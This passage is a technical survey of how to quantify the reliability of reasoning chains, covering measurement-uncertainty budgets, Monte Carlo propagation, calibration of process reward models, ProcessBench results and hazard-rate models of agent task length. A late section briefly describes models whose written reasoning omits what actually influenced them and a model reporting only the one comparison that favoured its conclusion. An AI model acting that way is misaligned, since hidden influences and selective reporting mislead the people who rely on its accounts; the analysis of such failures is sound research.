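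With more inputs, ignoring correlation can cause a larger error in the combined uncertainty. JCGM describes ten resistors, each calibrated against the same 1,000-ohm standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten equally. The formula without the covariance term gives 0.32 ohm. One way to avoid this problem is to make the common cause a separate input. The standard resistor would then appear once in the model, with a sensitivity coefficient of 10. Similarly, when two routes to a claim start from the same fetched table, the table should be counted once.

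To report an interval, the GUM multiplies u by a coverage factor k, usually 2 or 3, and calls the result the expanded uncertainty. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, k = 2 gives an interval that contains the true value about 95% of the time. For the paired plots, the gain would be 0.4 ± 0.2.

### The uncertainty budget

That interval accounts only for variation between plots. An uncertainty budget lists all the significant sources of uncertainty in a table and combines their contributions. Piano (2026) also calls this the spreadsheet method in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*. Suppose two more sources affect the irrigation result. The agency weighed all the grain on one scale, whose readings could be off by a constant percentage, with a standard uncertainty of 2%. Grain from the new schedule may also have been wetter or drier than the rest when weighed, which could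 have shifted the gain by up to 0.12 tonnes per hectare in either direction.

| Source | Type | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (t/ha) | Share of u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between plots | A | 0.10 t/ha | 1 | 0.100 | 67% |
| Moisture | B | 0.12/√3 = 0.069 t/ha | 1 | 0.069 | 32% |
| Scale | B | 0.02 | 0.4 t/ha | 0.008 | 0.4% |
| Combined | | | | 0.122 | 100% |

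A 2% scale error would shift both averages in the same direction by about 0.1 tonnes and change the gain by only 0.008 tonnes, so a better scale would not be worth the money. Measuring the moisture accurately would reduce the combined uncertainty from 0.122 to 0.100, about as much as doubling the number of plots.

The budget covers only the sources it lists. JCGM warns in its 2023 introduction that leaving out an important source or dependence can lead to wrong decisions. Counting a source twice is also a mistake. If moisture varied from plot to plot, part of its effect is already in the first row, and only the rest belongs in the second.

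The irrigation result is now 0.40 ± 0.24, and the interval lets us treat it as a step that is either correct or incorrect. The gain is almost certainly not exactly 0.4, but the claim that it lies between 0.16 and 0.64 has a probability of about 0.95 if there was no blunder. In the earlier illustration, the chance that both the fetch and the computation were correct was 0.97, so the reliability of the interval claim is 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92.

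### The Monte Carlo method

The law of propagation replaces f with a straight-line approximation near the estimate. The approximation is exact for a difference but can be very inaccurate for a ratio whose denominator is uncertain. Suppose the extra water costs €60 per hectare, so each extra tonne of wheat costs 60/0.4, or €150. The sensitivity coefficient is −60/0.4², and the law gives a standard uncertainty of €46 and an interval from about €60 to €240.

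The results of the numerical shortcut already suggest a problem. Raising the gain by one standard uncertainty lowers the cost by €35, while reducing it by the same amount raises the cost by €66. The two changes would be equal in size if the cost varied linearly with the gain.

The Monte Carlo method avoids the approximation. A program draws a random value for each input from a distribution that describes what is known about it, runs the calculation, and repeats this many thousands of times. If inputs are correlated, it draws them together from a joint distribution. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty of the output, whatever the shape of the output's distribution. In the irrigation case, 95% of the costs would fall between about €94 and €370. The law's interval is too low at both ends, by €130 at the upper end.

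JCGM treats the Monte Carlo result as the "gold standard" for checking whether the law of propagation of uncertainty is accurate enough in a particular case. The method suits tool-computed steps because the system already has the program and can usually rerun it with little compute. But Monte Carlo uses the same inputs and program as the law, so a missing source of uncertainty or a wrong formula will affect it just as much.

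### Results that are categories

The GUM's law combines uncertainties in quantities, but a reasoning step is either valid or invalid. Treating the probabilities that steps are invalid as standard uncertainties would give a figure that is too low. If ten independent steps each have a 0.01 probability of being invalid, the square root of the sum of the squares is 0.03, but the probability that at least one step is invalid is about 0.10. Adding squares works for quantities because an error that is too high can offset one that is too low, while invalid steps do not offset each other in this way.

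Metrologists have a related problem with results that are categories without a natural order, such as blood groups and species. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, note that the official vocabulary of metrology does not count assigning such a category as measurement. The GUM guides deal with categories only when they come from comparing a quantity with a limit. Other fields have their own guidance. For example, a guide to qualitative chemical analysis from the European network Eurachem and its international partner CITAC inspired part of the framework. In a chemical test for whether a substance is present, false positive and false negative rates correspond to the false acceptance and false rejection rates of a check on a reasoning step.

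The framework expresses uncertainty entirely through the probabilities it assigns to every possible category. Several measures can summarize these probabilities in one number, but they can give different results. Suppose two classifiers each assign a probability of 0.5 to their first choice among six categories. One divides the rest equally among the other five, while the other assigns 0.46 to a single alternative. On a scale from 0 for certainty to 1 for complete uncertainty, a measure based only on the first choice is 0.60 for both. Entropy, which uses all the probabilities, is 0.84 for the first classifier and 0.50 for the second. The choice of measure hardly matters for a step that is either valid or invalid, because one probability, the step reliability, determines the other.

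When a later calculation depends on the category, Bilson and colleagues carry the whole list forward. If category k has probability pₖ and would lead to a result with mean μₖ and standard uncertainty σₖ, the combined mean M is the sum of pₖμₖ, and

u² = sum of pₖσₖ² + sum of pₖ(μₖ − M)²

Suppose a tool classifies the soil of another farm as clay with probability 0.9 and as sand with probability 0.1. The expected gain from the new schedule is 0.4 on clay and 0.1 on sand, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.12. The combined mean is 0.37. The variance within the soil types is 0.0144 and the variance between their means is 0.0081, so the combined standard uncertainty u is 0.15. Using only the most likely soil type would have given a mean of 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.12. The formula can also include a possible mistake, such as a 2% chance that the yields are in the wrong units, but it is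 better to keep such a doubt separate because the combined mean and standard uncertainty may describe neither case well.

All this depends on accurate category probabilities, which may become inaccurate when conditions change. In one of the paper's case studies, a model trained to classify land from 2020 satellite data misclassified 1.2% of the test locations in 2020 and 5.7% in 2021. Its Brier score, scaled so that 0 is perfect, rose from 0.03 to 0.15.

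### Results near a threshold

A numerical error can make a later claim false when the result is close to a threshold. If wheat sells for €200 a tonne, the new schedule pays for itself only if it raises yields by more than 60/200, or 0.3 tonnes per hectare. The measured gain is 0.4, so a model might next write "the new schedule pays for itself". Even if the program ran perfectly, the true gain could be below 0.3. The threshold is 0.1 tonnes per hectare, or 0.82 standard uncertainties, below the estimate. If the true gain is normally distributed around the measured one, the claim is correct with probability 0.79. Multiplying by the 0.97 probability that the fetch and the computation were right lowers this to 0.77.

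The same comparison is much safer when the result is further from the limit:

| Measured gain (t/ha) | Probability that the true gain exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 |

The linear approximation can also distort this probability. If the model compares the cost of €150 per extra tonne with the price of €200, using the law's standard uncertainty of €46, it gets 0.86 instead of 0.79, because the law underestimates the chance of a very high cost.

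Metrologists call the comparison of a result with a limit conformity assessment. JCGM distinguishes the consumer's risk of accepting an item that fails the requirement from the producer's risk of rejecting one that meets it. A stricter acceptance limit than the requirement reduces the consumer's risk. If the model may say that the schedule meets the requirement only when the measured gain is at least 0.5, any such claim is at least 95% reliable. But a schedule with a true gain of 0.4, which meets the requirement, would pass only about one time in five.

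Errors in verdicts based on the same number are also correlated. Suppose another farm has higher costs and needs a gain of 0.35, which the true gain exceeds with probability 0.66. Multiplying this by 0.79, the probability that the gain exceeds 0.3, gives a probability of 0.52 that the schedule pays on both farms. The correct figure is 0.66, because any gain above 0.35 is also above 0.3. Someone who has only the two verdicts and their reliabilities can't work this out, so the chain should also pass on the measured gain and its uncertainty.

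## Model-generated steps and the scores given to them

The least reliable step in the irrigation chain is the last one, where the model concludes in prose that the new schedule raised yields. Its reliability of 0.76 was an assumption made for the illustration. Proof checkers and measurement standards can't supply such a number, so in practice it usually comes from a language model that reads the step and scores it. How the score can be used depends on what the scoring model learned to predict.

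### Training on human marks

A process reward model (PRM) is usually a language model that researchers have retrained to output a number between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for competition mathematics problems. Labelers rated a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The PRM learned to predict these labels, and its score for a step is the probability it assigns to the step being positive or neutral.

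Labelers stopped at the first step they marked negative. The process reward model (PRM) was therefore trained to estimate the probability that a step is correct given that every earlier step is correct, which is the conditional probability the chain rule requires. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct.

The product still only approximates the chain reliability R. The PRM scores each step before processing the next, so a step's score cannot reflect a later line that exposes a mistake in it. The PRM may also misjudge how common errors are in ordinary work, because only 14% of the marked solutions in its training data reached the right answer. The team mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, because marks on these improved the PRM more.

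Researchers usually use the scores to choose between solutions. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. Other systems use a PRM to decide which partial solutions to continue, or to provide the reward when training another model.

### Training on sampled continuations

Labeling steps by hand is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) automated it by counting how many continuations sampled from each step reach the known answer.

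Labels based on sampled continuations measure whether a step can lead to the correct answer, and they can be badly wrong about whether the step is valid. Suppose a system samples eight continuations and labels a step correct if any of them reaches the correct answer. If each continuation has a 20% chance of recovering from a wrong step, the system labels that step correct 83% of the time. If the problem is so hard that each continuation has only a 10% chance of succeeding after a valid step, the system labels that step wrong 43% of the time.

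Under the definition in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), a solution reaches the right answer if and only if all its steps are correct. One successful continuation therefore proves that the step is correct, and with unlimited continuations the rule would be exact. Real solutions break this condition whenever they reach the right answer despite an error.

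*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares PRMs trained on different kinds of labels. The first results column gives each PRM's score for finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, a test described below. The second gives the share of right answers when the PRM picks one of eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | Finding the first wrong step | Choosing among eight solutions |
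|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders, although the differences in the last column are small. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than all three PRMs. A PRM can choose well by recognizing right answers, without locating the error in an argument. Some seem to do this, since four other PRMs in the study gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

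Continuation labels did worst on hard problems, as expected from the arithmetic above. On one set of olympiad problems, the PRM trained on these labels found the first error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of correct ones. The Qwen team behind the study then kept only the training solutions for which the continuations and a judging model agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but a PRM trained on the rest was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the continuation labels.

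### Turning step scores into one score

To compare solutions, a system has to reduce each list of step scores to one number. Four common rules are to take the product, the minimum, the last score or the average. In this invented example, the choice of rule changes which of two solutions scores higher.

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | Three steps at 0.99, 0.80 and 0.99 | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
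| Product | 0.60 | 0.78 | Short |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.80 | Long |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.99 | Short |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.93 | Long |

If the scores are conditional step reliabilities, their product is R, and the short solution is more likely to be error-free. If they are unconditional and the dependence between steps is unknown, the Fréchet bounds put R between 0.50 and 0.95 for the long solution and between 0.78 and 0.80 for the short one, so either could have the higher R. The minimum score is the upper bound in each case, so it is an optimistic estimate of R.

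If the scores estimate future success, the last one is the right choice, since it takes account of the whole solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* found in practice that choosing answers by the last score worked better for PRMs trained on continuations, while using the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human marks or a model's judgments.

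The average step score estimates the share of steps that are correct, which readers rarely need to know. If 19 steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.01, the average is 0.94 but the product is 0.008.

As with stated confidences, the product of the step scores depends on how many steps the model writes. Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias against longer solutions. It hardly affected their choice of answers, since choosing by the minimum score was right 77.6% of the time and choosing by the product was right 78.2%. But for the ten-step solution in the table, the minimum is 0.95 and the product is 0.60, so a reader who takes the score as a probability would draw very different conclusions from the two.

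### Why a good ranking need not give a probability

Choosing the best solution only requires the scores to be in the right order. Squaring both products in the table would turn 0.78 and 0.60 into 0.61 and 0.36, and the short solution would still score higher. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that any transformation that preserves the order leaves the choice unchanged, so the most common use of PRMs does not need calibrated scores. The solutions being compared are also always for the same problem, so a PRM that scores every solution to hard problems 0.3 too high still picks the same ones, but its scores are useless for deciding which problems need a second look.

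A scorer can rank steps very well and still be badly calibrated. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B judge the steps of 3,400 mathematics solutions and recorded the probability it gave to its verdict. A correct step got a higher score than a wrong one 94% of the time, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.211. A correction fitted to 100 labelled solutions lowered the ECE to 0.015 without changing the 94% figure, because it kept the scores in the same order.

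Choosing the solution with the highest score can also make that score too optimistic. Suppose ten solutions each have a 0.7 chance of being correct, and a PRM scores each of them 0.6 or 0.8 at random. The scores average about 0.7, but the chosen solution will almost always have a score of 0.8.

Some systems produce scores meant only for ranking. *PRISM* (2026) keeps a solution's score below 0.3 if the verifier judges the final answer wrong, and at 0.5 or above if it judges the answer right. Verdicts on individual steps only affect the order within each group. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean the solution has a 50% chance of being correct.

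### Scores that overestimate success

Park and colleagues tested whether PRM scores match the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Six small language models wrote solutions to two sets of competition problems, MATH500 and the harder AIME. Each model then generated several continuations from each of many points in its own solutions. The researchers treated the share of continuations that reached the right answer as the true probability, and compared it with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best small PRMs at the time. They then retrained the PRM's final layer on solutions to 500 other problems. The table gives the ECE before and after retraining for three of the six models.

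| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, before → after | AIME, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. The most impressive improvement in the table is the least informative, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt. Always forecasting zero would have about the same ECE.

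These overestimates do not show that the PRM is equally wrong about validity. The Qwen team trained it to recognize correct steps and used continuations only to check whether success was possible at all. A weak model may begin an AIME problem with three valid steps and still have almost no chance of solving it. A score of 0.95 is reasonable for the validity of those steps but far too high as a forecast of success.

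Even a PRM that learned to forecast success learned it for a particular model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let v₁ be the chance of success if the model that produced the training labels continues the solution, and v₂ the chance if the model now in use does. Then

score − v₂ = (score − v₁) + (v₁ − v₂)

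If the score is 0.80, v₁ is 0.75 and v₂ is 0.45, the PRM's own error is 0.05 and the change of model adds 0.30. In their experiments on problems with images, the PRM's errors on familiar problems centred on zero when the same model continued the solutions. When a weaker model continued them, the scores were too high on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

When a system uses the scores to decide how many attempts to make at a problem, overestimates lead it to make too few. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one right answer with probability C takes log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. For C = 0.99, that is 2 attempts when p is 0.9 and 44 when p is 0.1. With the original scores, Park and colleagues' system made barely more than one attempt per MATH500 problem, and Llama-3.1-8B got 46.7% right. With a cautious estimate from the recalibrated PRM, it made 23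 attempts on average and got 62.2%, close to the 64.4% it reached with 64 attempts on every problem.

### Adding a spread to each score

A label from 16 continuations is itself uncertain. If 12 succeed, the true chance might be 0.6 or 0.9, but ordinary training treats it as exactly 0.75. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* instead trains a PRM to output a distribution over the chance of success. It has a mean m, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the PRM is more certain of the mean. The standard deviation is

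√(m(1 − m)/(κ + 1))

With a mean of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.18 if κ is 4 and 0.04 if κ is 99. The chance that one continuation succeeds is 0.8 either way, but the estimate might change more with new evidence when κ is 4, which is useful for deciding where to sample again.

Penalizing uncertain steps improved the choice among 16 solutions by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. A system that used the spread to decide when to stop and which partial solutions to continue needed 17% to 34% fewer tokens than one that always generated 16 full solutions, and was slightly more accurate. The ability to detect wrong steps stayed about the same. Better selection and lower token use don't establish that a mean of 0.8 corresponds to success 80% of the time.

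### Calibrating with a hundred labelled solutions

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the probability that a step is correct, which is closer to what R requires. They gave Qwen3.8-27B a new output stage that assigns probabilities to named options, and called the result a decision model. It had no training on step labels. They then adjusted its scores with a Platt fit, which changes the log-odds of every score with the same two constants:

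new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

For example, if a is 0.5 and b is 0, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Fitting on 100 labelled solutions cut the decision model's step-level ECE from 0.073 to 0.011. The solutions had about five labelled steps each, so this took nearly 500 step labels. The table compares three sources of step scores after calibration on the same number of solutions.

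| Source of the step scores | ECE | Brier score | Correct step scores above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0.011 | 0.041 | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.012 | 0.051 | 95.4% |
| Token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B | 0.015 | 0.058 | 94.0% |

The ECEs are almost the same, but the Brier scores show that the decision model separates correct from wrong steps best.

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.011 can still matter in a long chain. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 0.95 probability of being correct, given that the earlier steps are correct. If the scores overstate each probability by 0.011, the estimated probability that all 20 steps are correct is 0.45 instead of 0.36. Whole runs therefore need their own calibration test.

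The solutions used for fitting also came from the same benchmark as the test solutions. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied one fit to a small model's final answers on problems it mostly failed, the average score was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were right. Of the answers with uncorrected scores above 0.9, 87% were right in mathematics but only 74% in programming, where the judge read the code without running it. Refitting on 100 programming answers lowered the calibration error there from 0.142 to 0.090, so a new subject needs both new labels and a new test.

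### ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions, in which experts marked the first wrong step, if any. A checker has to find that step or report that there is none. A PRM does this with a score cutoff. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step scoring below 0.5 as the error.

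ProcessBench scores a checker by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error and the share of correct solutions it accepts. A checker that accepted everything would therefore score zero. On the hardest set, OpenAI's o1-mini found the first error in 74.8% of flawed solutions and accepted 91.7% of correct ones, for an F1 of 82.4. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the best method of guessing from a step's position found the first error in about 19% to 23% of flawed solutions, while two small language models found it in 32% to 52%.

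The table gives average F1 over the four sets of problems. GPRM is the system of Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*.

| Checker | Year | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 2023 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 2024 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2025 | 73.5 |
| GPRM-14B | 2026 | 75.8 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model | 2026 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | 78.3 |
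| o1-mini as a judge | 2024 | 87.9 |

A general reasoning model from 2024 got the best result, probably because it works through the solution at length before judging it, while most PRMs score solutions in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues did not include newer reasoning models, which would probably do better.

F1 cannot be converted into a false acceptance rate, because it counts a flawed solution as a failure if the checker flags the wrong step. GPRM shows the checker the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones, whereas some other methods show it only premises it has already accepted. Without the later steps, Zhang and colleagues' checker flagged the right step in 49.2% of cases, flagged another step in 37.6% and found no error in 13.2%. If the aim is only to reject flawed solutions, the false acceptance rate is therefore 13.2%, not 50.8%. Adding the later steps reduced wrong-step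 flags to 15.7% of cases, mainly because those steps showed that an odd-looking detour worked out.

Flawed arguments that reach the right answer matter most for R, because checking the answer cannot reveal them. ProcessBench has 521 of these. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team's 72B PRM found the error in 58.1% of them, averaged over the four sets, and its 7B PRM in 53.9%. None of the other PRMs the team tested reached 40%.

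### Harder tests and other subjects

Results on one test do not reliably predict results on another. On PRMBench, which grades PRMs on many types of error, GPRM-14B scored 74.6 and o1-mini 68.8, the reverse of their order on ProcessBench. *Hard2Verify*, on which strong models missed many errors, uses frontier models' solutions to recent open-ended olympiad problems. It counts every step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong, so each label reflects the whole argument up to that step rather than the validity of a single inference.

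Checking the work of AI agents is even harder. On Agent Error Bench, a set of failed agent runs, GPRM-14B found the earliest wrong step in 54% of cases. GPT-4.1 found it in 28% of cases when asked directly and in 45% as part of a system designed for debugging agents.

PRMs trained on mathematics help little in most other subjects. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PRM scores to weight a vote among 16 answers. With the Qwen team's PRM, this beat an unweighted vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, but by only 0.35 in law and 0.20 in history. Training on several subjects helped, although Zeng and colleagues estimate that only about 75% of their automatically labelled solutions were labelled correctly, compared with around 80% for Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Labelling errors this common limit any calibration test that relies on such labels.

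Specialized training can make a model much better at detecting wrong steps. On laboratory protocols in biology, *BioPRM* (2026) reports an average precision of 84% for its own model on this task, compared with 35% for VersaPRM. At its chosen cutoff, the specialized model caught 70.3% of the wrong steps and rejected 1.6% of the correct ones. Passing this check therefore multiplies the odds that a step is correct by 0.984/0.297, or 3.3. The published precision implies that about 89% of the steps were correct before the check, which would rise to 96% among those that passed.

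### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A system without a PRM can ask a language model whether a step is correct and read the probabilities of the possible replies. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the probability of a "no error" verdict as the step score and multiplies these scores over the solution. As the results for Qwen3.8-27B show, such probabilities can rank steps well but need calibration. They can also depend on the order of the options in the prompt. Without averaging over both orders, Agnihotri and Kapoor's token-probability judge lost 8.8 points of accuracy on one benchmark, while their decision model lost at most 0.8 points on any benchmark.

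The probability a model gave to the words of a step is different from its confidence that the step is correct. "Yields rose by 0.4 tonnes" and "the gain was 0.4 tonnes" make the same claim, but the model may give one wording a much higher probability than the other. A low probability may therefore reflect unusual phrasing rather than doubt about the claim.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when the provider does not reveal token probabilities, but the numbers tend to be too high, as they were for whole tasks in King and colleagues' experiments. Calibration can correct the average, but it cannot separate good steps from bad ones if the model states 90% for both. As with self-checking, a model rating its own steps also has the same blind spots it had when writing them.

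### Whether the written steps led to the answer

All these scores apply to what the model wrote, which may not be how it reached its answer. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, according to studies, the written reasoning of recent reasoning models may leave out what in the prompt influenced them. The miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found probably came from memory, a source the written reasoning also left out.

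In other cases, the written steps clearly affect the answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and had their judge mark the first wrong step in each. They then let the model continue from just before and just after that step. It reached the right answer 13.3% of the time without the marked step and 6.9% with it. Including a randomly chosen step made almost no difference, with success rates of 9.1% and 9.7%. The wrong step therefore misled the model, at least on problems it found hard.

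How the model found its answer doesn't affect R, because an argument with true premises and valid inferences supports its conclusion even if the model wrote it after finding the answer. The way the model found the answer affects only q, the chance that the conclusion is right even though the argument is flawed. That chance depends on how reliable the model's memory or the hint in its prompt was.

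Scores based on continuations are more vulnerable because a model that can produce the answer without the earlier steps may reach it from almost any starting point. A wrong step could then get the same 0.9 as a valid one. Making a major change to a step can expose this, since an answer that stays the same probably did not depend on that step.

A model can leave out results that weaken its conclusion even when every step it writes is valid. Suppose the irrigation model compared yields in four ways and reported only the one that showed a gain. If the schedule has no effect and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of showing a gain anyway, the chance that at least one does is 19%. The conclusion does not rely on the three unreported comparisons, so they are not steps in its chain, but they weaken the evidence for it. A PRM can take them into account only if it is given the log of what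 the model tried as well as the final report.

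## How errors accumulate in measured chains

The simplest model of a long chain gives every step the same error rate, e. If the system never repairs an error, a chain of n steps is free of errors with probability

R = (1 − e)ⁿ

This is the chain rule with each step's conditional reliability set to 1 − e, so it assumes that the error rate, given that all earlier steps are correct, is the same at every step.

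Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

For a success rate of one half, the chain length n is 69 steps when the error rate per step e is 0.01, and 693 when e is 0.001. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows chains ten times as long, although it adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps.

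Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) derive the same exponential decline in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* by assuming that a question requires a number of elementary operations, each with the same independent chance of success. A model's accuracy on two unrelated questions asked together should then equal the product of its accuracies on each. This did not hold when they tested ten open reasoning models on 250 pairs of competition problems. The average deviation in log accuracy ranged from 69% to 237% of the predicted value, depending on the model. A deviation of 69% would turn a predicted accuracy of 0.56 into about 0.37 or 0.84. Some of the deviation is noise, because each model answered each question only eight times.

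### Error rates that rise along a chain

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

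Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, controlling the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. It fell further as they put more errors into the history. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and larger models were not more resistant to it.

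Self-conditioning does not directly lower the chance of an error-free run, because it begins only after an error. But it makes the average accuracy of late steps a poor guide to their reliability after a correct history. Suppose the error rate is 0.01 after a correct history and 0.05 after any mistake. After 100 steps, 37% of runs are still free of errors, so the next step has an average reliability of 0.965 across all runs, compared with 0.99 in the error-free runs.

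Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before answering, and these models also completed far longer chains of additions within a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions. Its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably complete longer chains.

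Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, report an error rate that grows with depth. Their main test asks a model to rearrange 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours, in puzzles that need between 1 and 60 swaps. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps. If the error rate per swap were constant, it would have solved about 47% at 30 swaps and 29% at 50. It solved 34% at 30 swaps and below 10% beyond 50. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles also rejected a constant rate.

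Guo and colleagues describe GPT-4o's error rate at step d as

e(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d

The error rates at steps 1 to n then add up to 0.02n + 0.0005n(n + 1), and the chance of an error-free chain is at most e (about 2.718) raised to minus that sum. This bound falls to one half at about 22 steps, compared with about 35 at a constant error rate of 0.02. For a 95% chance of success, the limit is between two and three steps. Across the twelve models tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell to one half at depths between 19 and 31.

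The evidence for this formula is weaker than the evidence that accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. Guo and colleagues inferred the error rates from overall accuracy at each depth instead of counting errors made after only correct moves. They also compared different puzzles, so deeper puzzles may be harder at every move. The result applies only to tasks in which the model must track an exact state and one error ruins the answer. When the models could call an exact search program, they solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, compared with 17% to 42% on their own. GPT-4o's accuracy with the program declined only from 94% to 82% over the whole range of depths. Moving exact bookkeeping from the model to a tool can therefore change how reliability falls with length, as well as its starting level.

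For their theoretical analysis in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, Gan, Liao and Liu (2025) assume a much steeper decline, with the chance of a correct step shrinking by a factor of 2.7 at every further step. Under this assumption, if step 10 is the last one a model is certain to get right, its chance of getting steps 11 and 12 both right could be as low as 5%. They chose the formula for convenience and also give results for a more general one. Their supporting experiment found that longer answers to grade-school problems shared less information per token with the reference answer. This is indirect evidence, since harder problems tend to have longer answers.

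### Failure rates on tasks of different lengths

For realistic tasks, researchers often know only whether each attempt succeeded, so they study how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it, and summarizes an agent by its 50% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If longer tasks contain more steps, each of which could end the attempt, an agent might have a constant chance of failing per minute of human time, known as a constant hazard rate. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope, and the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

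In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)ᵏ)

The constant c sets the scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives:

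| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success rate on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The 99% figures are very uncertain. The log-logistic, another standard curve, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

A curve fitted to many tasks combined cannot show how the hazard changes within one task, however well it fits. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour on half of all tasks and 2 per hour on the other, harder half. The average rate starts at 1.05 per hour. After an hour, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining attempts is 0.35 per hour, although the rate has not changed for any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that mixtures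 of constant rates can reproduce any Weibull curve with k below 1. Mixtures of tasks on which the hazard rises can also produce such a curve.

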